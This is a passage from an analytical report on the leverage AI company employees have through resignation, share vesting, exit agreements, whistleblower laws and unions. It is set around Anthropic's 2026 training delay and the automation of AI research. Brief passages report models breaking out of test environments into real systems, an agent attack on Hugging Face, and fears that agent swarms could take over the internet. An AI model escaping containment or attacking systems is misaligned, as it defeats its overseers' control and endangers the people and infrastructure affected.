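Coxon had little power within Anthropic. Even if replacing him cost $20 million, the hypothetical figure for a researcher who builds models, that would be a tiny sum for a company about to raise $81 billion. But when he resigned, he reached legislators, journalists and voters, over whom Anthropic had no authority. A resignation like this works mainly by increasing the reputational cost in the earlier formula and making government intervention more likely.

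According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), dozens of members of Congress, including a few Republicans, called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a kill switch into AI systems. Others wanted a select committee.

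The Republican leaders of both chambers showed no urgency. The House planned to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Coxon did not persuade every Democrat. One senior member, who spoke anonymously, said "I think he's wrong" and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, and he agreed. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovered from AI companies. Like the Dodd-Frank rewards, the bill would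 offer nothing for warnings about legal conduct, such as developing AI quickly.

When Coxon left Anthropic, he gave up what influence he had there. He could no longer argue against a training run before it began or show colleagues a worrying result, and his knowledge of the company's plans began to date. He also could not control how outsiders used his warning. Sanders used it to argue for a ban, while another congressman responded that "we need AI to flourish". Hubinger and Marks kept their access to Anthropic's work, but they also had more to lose by criticising the company.

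The two forms of influence can help each other, because a departing employee draws attention and colleagues who remain can confirm that the concern is real and current. Few outsiders would have noticed what Hubinger and Marks thought if Coxon had not resigned, and Hubinger and Marks made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood the company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

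Days after Coxon resigned, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a swarm of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months.

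Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and he promised to do so immediately by giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, but the terms OpenAI agreed with evaluators in November were narrower.

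The timing does not establish that Coxon prompted Amodei's promise. METR had already been examining OpenAI's records in August, and a company would probably need more than a few days to plan such an arrangement. Coxon may still have influenced when Amodei made the promise and how strongly he worded it, even if Anthropic had already planned it. OpenAI's leaders kept discussing pacing with their staff. In October, Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

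On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

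Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan added that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

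Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was itself a sacrifice. A third thought a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone inside would expose it, which depends on employees being willing to speak up.

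### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while the training run waits, so they can presumably make up most of the lost time once it starts.

In the same model, the 14-day waiting period matters more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly took over the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland and his colleagues also want a much longer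 slowdown, so they may be more inclined to see a short one as inadequate.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks might erase a large share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous system.

### Staff pressure and its rivals

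Anthropic had several reasons unrelated to its staff for delaying the run. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. According to Huxiu, Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first safety incident he had felt physically. In the days before Amodei's announcement, rumours circulated that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them and some experts thought them exaggerated, but such a discovery would have been a strong reason to improve security.

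Politics could also explain the delay. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement. A company that wants Congress to impose such rules can strengthen its case by following some of them first. A voluntary White House accord had already endorsed similar access for evaluators.

Anthropic was losing support among people who cared about AI safety. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. In mid-November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

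The share offering might have affected the decision in either direction. Executives may have waited until after the sale to announce a delay that could worry investors, and the money Anthropic raised made the delay easier to afford. They may also have wanted to reassure new shareholders that the company would avoid a disaster. The share price rose, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, though the rise could also have reflected other news.

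Staff pressure is hard to separate from some of these causes because employees helped create them. Coxon's posts influenced public opinion and Congress, and the July petition gave politicians a reason to take pacing seriously. If Amodei acted because he feared a new law, he might have been responding partly to Coxon, his former employee.

Recruits may also have influenced the companies. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If so, researchers can change what a company does by declining its offer and giving the reason.

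Amodei's account draws on first-hand experience of hiring thousands of people, but it gives no examples of the practices, and it flatters his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals might then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

### What would count as evidence of influence

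When several causes all push a company the same way, its decision reveals little about any one of them. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that staff pressure made a real difference at Anthropic. If it did, the chance of a delay was 30 percent. If it did not, the chance was still 20 percent, because of the incidents, politicians and protesters. After hearing about the delay, the outsider should raise the probability that staff mattered only from 50 to 60 percent:

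**(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6**

Internal company documents could change that estimate much more. Suppose a message shows an executive agreeing to the delay because researchers would otherwise refuse to start the run. If such a message is 20 times as likely to exist when staff pressure mattered as when it did not, the probability rises from 60 to about 97 percent.

In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to report on an argument between OpenAI staff and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The account starts on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. Messages like these can show who objected, what they asked for and whether an executive changed course before or after outsiders became involved. They can also mislead if the leaker leaves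 out messages that suggest another cause.

The details of a decision can also show who influenced it. Amodei's essay includes a 14-day wait. If researchers had asked for one in an internal memo, and no politician or protester had mentioned one, that would suggest the researchers influenced the decision. The transfer of more than 100 employees would be better evidence of employee influence if many of them had asked to stop building models and had threatened to leave. If managers chose them because the security team was too small, the transfer would suggest ordinary planning.

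Comparing companies is less reliable. Employees at OpenAI and Meta also signed the July petition, and neither company announced the same delay, but both differ from Anthropic in their leaders, finances and progress on their next models. It would help to know how many job candidates each company lost over its approach to safety, and whether executives saw those numbers before changing a policy.

Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. If it starts training on schedule, that could mean staff were satisfied or executives overruled them. An extension would be more informative if a competitor had just released a better model and Anthropic's researchers had asked in writing for more time.

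## How contracts, shares and law affect leaving and speaking

The consequences of leaving or speaking out depend on the terms of an employee's shares, the agreements they have signed and the law where they work. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but he could criticise the company immediately. A Google DeepMind engineer in London who had signed that company's lifelong ban on criticism would have risked a lawsuit by criticising it after leaving.

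### Vesting

Vesting is the schedule by which shares promised to an employee become the employee's own. American technology companies commonly spread a grant over four years. New staff often earn nothing until they have stayed for a minimum period, called a cliff, and then earn the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Anyone who leaves loses their unvested shares.

A shorter vesting cliff, the period employees must work before they earn any shares, makes it cheaper to quit a new job they dislike. OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to The Wall Street Journal. Fidji Simo told staff that she wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had earned any shares.

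Suppose an employee has $4 million in unvested shares, with $1 million vesting at the end of each quarter for the next year. Leaving today costs the employee all $4 million, and leaving after six months costs $2 million. If a rival offers $3 million in new shares, moving there today costs only $1 million. A university or a nonprofit can rarely afford to match such an offer. Vesting therefore costs people who leave the industry on principle more than it costs people who join a competitor.

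The same $4 million matters far less to someone who is already rich. An employee with $200,000 in savings who leaves today gives up about 95 percent of the wealth they would have had a year later, ignoring salary and tax. A colleague with $40 million in vested, easily sold shares would give up about 9 percent.

Employees who plan to resign once their shares have vested may never reach that point, because companies usually grant more shares before the old ones finish vesting. Executives know how much each person would lose by leaving, so they may doubt a threat to resign from someone with millions of dollars still to vest. Unvested shares also make it riskier to object and stay. An at-will employer can dismiss a critic a week before a large instalment vests, and the critic loses that instalment unless the grant or a severance deal provides otherwise.

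### Company-run share sales

Vested shares in a private company can be hard to turn into cash. The company usually has to approve any sale, and many companies let staff sell only in occasional tender offers, in which investors buy shares at a set price. The company chooses when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. An employee whose shares are worth millions can therefore lack the cash to live on during a dispute.

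Anthropic held a tender offer in 2026 at a $350 billion valuation. According to Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO*, so many current and former employees kept their shares that investors couldn't buy as many as they wanted. Selling gave people some independence from the company, while those who kept their shares had more to lose from anything that might damage it before it went public, including their own criticism.

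### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares in other awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) values their holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

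Few of these employees have $44 million to spend, because early employees own much more than recent ones and totals like these normally include awards that have not vested. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, which suggests the typical holding is closer to $10 million.

Staff also couldn't sell all their shares at once, because they had agreed to a lock-up, a ban on selling for a set period after an offering. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35 percent becomes eligible after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million that day and could sell another $3.5 million in early 2027, if the price stayed the same. The remaining $5.5 million would stay locked up until later release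 dates.

Shareholders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More shares, including some that belong to Anthropic's business partners, come out of lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow after the annual results, and the rest are released over the next year. An earlier version of the prospectus attached further caps and conditions to these dates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

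Unlike vesting, a lock-up doesn't tie people to their jobs. MarketWatch lists former employees among those who could sell on the first day, so someone who resigns can keep their vested shares and sell them later. A prospectus template from the law firm Cooley, *shares eligible for future sale*, treats vesting and lock-ups as separate restrictions, and an employee has to satisfy both before selling.

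But a lock-up gives people who have left a reason to keep quiet. A former employee with $9 million in locked-up shares would lose $450,000 if they published a warning that reduced the share price by 5 percent, while someone who had already sold their shares would lose nothing.

The offering therefore made some staff freer and gave others a reason to stay. Before it, an employee thinking of resigning could gain a lot by waiting for the next instalment to vest and for a chance to sell. Since then, anyone with enough vested shares has been able to raise some cash, and each release of shares for sale makes it easier to live without a salary. Recent recruits have gained little freedom because most of their shares have yet to vest. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of many departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Departures in the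 first two weeks would be a poor guide to whether that will happen, since the next release reserved for staff comes only after the annual results.

Waiting to sell is risky too. Anthropic's stock closed at $88.30 on its second day, below the $111.50 at which trading had opened, and MarketWatch warned that so many extra shares could push the price down further. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its offering, which hurt employees who had kept them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

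Staff of a listed company must also not trade on inside information. A safety researcher who knows about a serious fault in an unreleased model may break the law by selling shares before investors hear of it. According to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*, Anthropic was considering before the offering whether to make employees sell through schedules that fixed the timing, amount and price in advance, but had not decided. Such a schedule would make it harder to accuse an objector of insider trading, but would stop them from selling shares quickly for money if they wanted to quit.

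Ordinary shares give employees almost no formal voice. Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back equity that departing employees had already earned. Employees held share-like units in its for-profit business, and those who left had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested units. The release also barred them from ever criticising OpenAI and from disclosing the ban.

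Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he quit that April. He said the units he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued them at about $1.7 million. People who did sign could not explain their silence without breaking the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to make any.

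Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if departing employees refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed.

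Piper then published the documents. OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign a long and complicated agreement, and a company representative told one who wanted more time that not signing could affect their equity. Altman's signature was on corporate papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back units or prevent their sale. This casts doubt on his statement that he did not know, although chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

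Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI could still have excluded its critics from tender offers, which were almost the only way to sell units. In June it said it would treat current and former staff equally, CNBC reported. In an earlier sale, the limit had been $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones.

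The threat of cancelling units could work without being carried out, because people who signed gave OpenAI no reason to cancel theirs. OpenAI's record of never cancelling units therefore doesn't show that the clause was harmless. In the earlier invented example, a silence agreement lowered the expected cost of dismissing an objector by $20 million. OpenAI's clause could save a similar amount each time someone left, for the cost of some legal drafting, as long as nobody exposed it.

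In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's older agreements with staff. They alleged the agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations and get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities. A commission rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

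### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including every signer who still worked at OpenAI. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

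The signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to stop retaliating against critics by threatening their vested pay. They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also argued that staff should be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets, and that companies should not punish people who publish confidential information about a risk after every other channel has failed.

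That last request is the hardest for a company to accept. A researcher might sincerely conclude that internal channels had failed even though managers had considered the complaint and disagreed. If the researcher then published details of an unreleased model, the harm could be permanent. The signers limited the request to cases where no adequate process existed or the process had failed, but someone still has to judge whether the process has failed.

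Companies have adopted the other requests unevenly. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against people raising safety concerns. It later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising a safety concern or disclosing that the clause exists. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, of the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind was slower, and did not agree to ease its lifelong ban for new hires until November 2026, after Sofia Liguori published her contract.

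A company's own policy is easier to change than a law, and the company usually decides whether a manager has broken that policy. OpenAI had a published policy promising no retaliation at the time of the 2026 dismissals, and the two sides disagreed about whether retaliation had occurred.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause stops a former employee from working for a rival for a set period. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and a law in force since 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately, but may not take trade secrets. When xAI sued a former engineer in 2025 over files it said he had copied, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

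British courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Employers can also keep departing employees away from competitors by giving them a long notice period and placing them on garden leave, when they receive full pay but do no work and cannot start another job. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote that people contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes.

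A year away makes a researcher less valuable to a rival, because methods change quickly and the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rival may offer less or hire someone in California instead, so threatening to join it gives the researcher less leverage. DeepMind still loses the researcher's work and has to pay them, but its competitors gain less.

Paid garden leave can help someone who wants to leave the industry by providing a year's income while they look for work at a university or a charity. An objector in California would have to live on savings during that search. Employees on garden leave still owe the company loyalty and confidentiality, however, so criticising it in public may be unwise until the leave ends.

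### Whistleblower laws

Contracts cannot remove every right to speak. California's governor asked a group of scholars for advice on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "clear whistleblower protections" as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. California passed SB 53 three months later.

The table shows the main protections as of December 2026. For New York and Illinois, it lists general whistleblower statutes that predate those states' AI laws.

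| Law | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI law | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
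| New York's Labor Law, section 740, in force | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | An activity they reasonably believe to be illegal, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, in force | Employees | An activity they believe in good faith to be illegal, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A supervisor, company officer or government agency | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees |
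| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of AI technology | A manager, federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law |

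SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, so an employee who fears that the army will legally misuse a model can't rely on this ground.

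Covered employees have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company, which holds the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and people who use it should receive monthly updates on the investigation.

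New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act has no whistleblower section, but it makes New York's older whistleblower statute more useful, because an employee who learns that the company has hidden an incident will be able to report a violation of law, which is easier to establish than a danger to the public. The employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

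Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers there must undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Staff could also talk to the auditor as someone outside the company.

Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts or compulsory arbitration to remove these rights. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

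The European rules cover more kinds of people than SB 53 and allow some disclosures to the press. A worker may go public after reporting to an authority that fails to act in time, or immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. An employer that punishes the worker must prove it had another reason. Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, so DeepMind's London staff depend on a 1998 British law. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety, among other things. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than those to an employer or regulator. A contract cannot override this protection, so even DeepMind's lifelong ban could not lawfully prevent every warning.

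When a company goes public, its American employees also gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. If they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress and the company retaliates, they can claim reinstatement and back pay. Anthropic's staff gained this protection with the offering. If executives told investors that a model had passed its safety tests when it hadn't, a researcher could report possible fraud without proving that the model was dangerous.

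### Dangerous decisions that break no law

Suppose a company cuts the testing of a new model from six weeks to two because a rival is about to release one. No American statute sets a minimum length for testing. SB 53 protects a tester in California only if they reasonably believe the shortcut creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaks the law in some other way. A tester who thinks the chance of disaster has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 might find it hard to meet that standard, although a tenfold increase could matter enormously.

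A company's own promises can close part of the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promised six weeks of testing in its framework, cutting that to two would be a violation that staff could report. The requirement also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to break.

The tester's colleague who trained the model has weaker legal protection. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage risks, and training the model may not count as either. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. New York and Illinois protect reports of serious dangers even when no law is broken, but many frontier researchers work in California.

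Legal protection for a disclosure depends as much on who receives it as on its subject. Coxon published his warning on social media, and none of the American whistleblower laws in the table lists the public as a recipient. SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR. A researcher who tells an evaluator about a fault without permission could therefore lack the protection they would have if they told the attorney general, who may understand the fault less well.

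There are reasons for these limits. A newspaper article about a flaw in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it, whereas regulators can keep the flaw secret. If the law protected every employee who thought a decision was unsafe, a company could hardly dismiss anyone who disagreed with its plans. But the people most worried about AI are often concerned about decisions that are legal, such as how fast to develop it.

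### Joint protest under American labour law

American employees also have a right to protest together under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection" whether or not the employees belong to a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven workers who had no union and had made no formal demand before their employer fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

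The act protects a protest only if it concerns the workers' interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that it did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The board found that they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves and their colleagues.

Employees who criticise their employer's product can lose legal protection from dismissal, even during a labour dispute. In 1949, technicians in a contract dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal in 1953, treating the leaflets as disloyalty to the employer.

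By this reasoning, the act may well not protect a letter that opposes a military contract as immoral. It should protect the 2026 petition against the recording of Meta employees' keystrokes, which was about working conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that employees may also campaign on political questions that affect them as workers, but it added that the connection can become too remote. Staff with a moral objection can sometimes bring it closer to the act's protection by asking for something that affects their own jobs, such as the right to refuse an assignment or written rules on whom they may talk to. The company could grant such a request and still keep the contract.

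The National Labor Relations Act offers only modest remedies to highly paid people. An employee has six months to file a charge, and the National Labor Relations Board can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot fine the company. A case can take years, by which time a sought-after researcher will have found another job. The board deducts those earnings from back pay, so the company may owe little. Senior researchers who supervise others generally have no rights under the act.

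### Union recognition in Britain

In Britain, a union can force an employer to bargain. It must first ask the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, as the unions at Google DeepMind did in November 2026. The committee decides which staff belong to the bargaining unit, the group for whom the union would negotiate, and checks that at least 10 percent of them are union members. It can then order a ballot, or grant recognition without one if most of the unit already belongs to the union.

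Unions have had to win both a majority of the votes and the support of 40 percent of the whole unit. If 600 of the 1,200 staff voted, 301 votes would be a majority, but the union would have needed 480. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removes the 40 percent requirement, so staff who don't vote would no longer, in effect, count as votes against the union. The government scheduled the change for April 2026.

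If a union wins recognition through the committee, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides may agree to discuss other subjects, but the union can't force the employer to. Google therefore has a strong legal basis for refusing to bargain over military contracts, which were central to the DeepMind union's demands.

Strikes can cover somewhat more, because British law protects a union that calls one over a dispute mainly about employment, including how an employer allocates work. A dispute over whether individuals must work on military projects might qualify, while one over Google's choice of customers probably would not. The union must also hold a ballot and give notice. The secret "research strikes" that DeepMind organisers considered would meet neither requirement, and Google could treat them as a breach of contract if it found out.

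## What happens to leverage as AI does more of the research

Share sales and whistleblower laws can make it easier to leave or speak out, but a threat to leave pressures a company only if it needs the person. If AI can do most of a researcher's job, the company loses less when that researcher quits. Lovely says AI researchers are working frantically to make themselves obsolete, and warns them that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first, then ours."

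In the invented contract example, a company would give up $500 million only if more than 40 researchers threatened to leave, because replacing each one would cost $20 million. Suppose AI agents could do most of a departing researcher's work, reducing the replacement cost to $5 million. If executives still see an even chance that the threat is real, each person who joins adds only $2.5 million to the expected cost of refusing. The reputational cost remains $100 million, so more than 160 people must join before refusing is expected to cost more than $500 million. A team of 100 would not have enough leverage to win this demand even if everyone signed.

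Research automation could also make the threat to quit less believable. If rivals can do more with fewer people, they will make fewer job offers, and executives will have less reason to think anyone will leave. If executives put the chance of that at one in four, more than 320 people must join the threat for it to work.

A lone objector would lose protection too. In the earlier dismissal example, the company kept a critic who would cost $20 million to replace but fired one who would cost $2 million. As replacement gets cheaper, more researchers will be in the second critic's position, with little protection except the threat of publicity.

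### What the automation figures measure

AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), collects the companies' own figures on this. The report uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, including reviewing the work and making decisions about it.

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that an earlier figure, more than 80 percent for May, was the share of merged lines that the company could attribute to Claude. That share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The measure gives a line that fixes a serious fault the same weight as one that tidies up a file.

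Much of this code also adds to what engineers write themselves rather than replacing it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now merges 800, and Claude writes 90 percent of them, the engineer still writes 80, only a fifth fewer than before. Some engineers have stopped writing code, but they direct Claude and review what it produces, and the measure doesn't count that work.

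AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI completed most of a task from a broad request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the work. The measure weights tasks by the human working time they take and relies partly on ratings by Claude, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic found no kind of research work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

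This figure measures tasks, whereas leverage depends on people. The index would be about the same whether AI led a quarter of every researcher's tasks or all the tasks of a quarter of the researchers. In the first case, the company would still need somebody to do the remaining tasks when a researcher left. In the second, it might barely notice when one of the researchers whose tasks AI led quit.

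At OpenAI, agents worked 5.7 days for every day of human work in the research organisation, up from 3.1 in mid-August, according to the company's November report. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI adds up the time its agents spend running, including agents started by other agents, and converts it into eight-hour days. The latest figure equals about 46 hours of running time per human workday, spread across several agents at once. The total includes time agents spend on failed attempts.

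OpenAI's success rates are more informative. It estimated that, for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and part of the improvement may come from choosing better. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

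To measure how replaceable a researcher is, a company would have to compare a team's progress with and without that person, with agents available in both cases. None of these figures comes from such a comparison. OpenAI came closest with a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But when people quit, the company gains no agents in exchange and has fewer people to direct the ones it already had. Respondents may also have imagined giving up their least useful colleagues, whereas the people with leverage are the ones a team would least want to lose. A company could learn more by tracking what happens to projects when someone goes on parental leave.

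### Why the remaining human work may matter more

Automation can make some people harder to replace. A process made up of several steps can go only as fast as its slow steps allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *a* of the work in no time, and people do the rest as slowly as before, then

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)**

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and running experiments take 90, and people spend the other 10 choosing what to test and deciding which results to trust. Even if AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the company could go at most ten times as fast.

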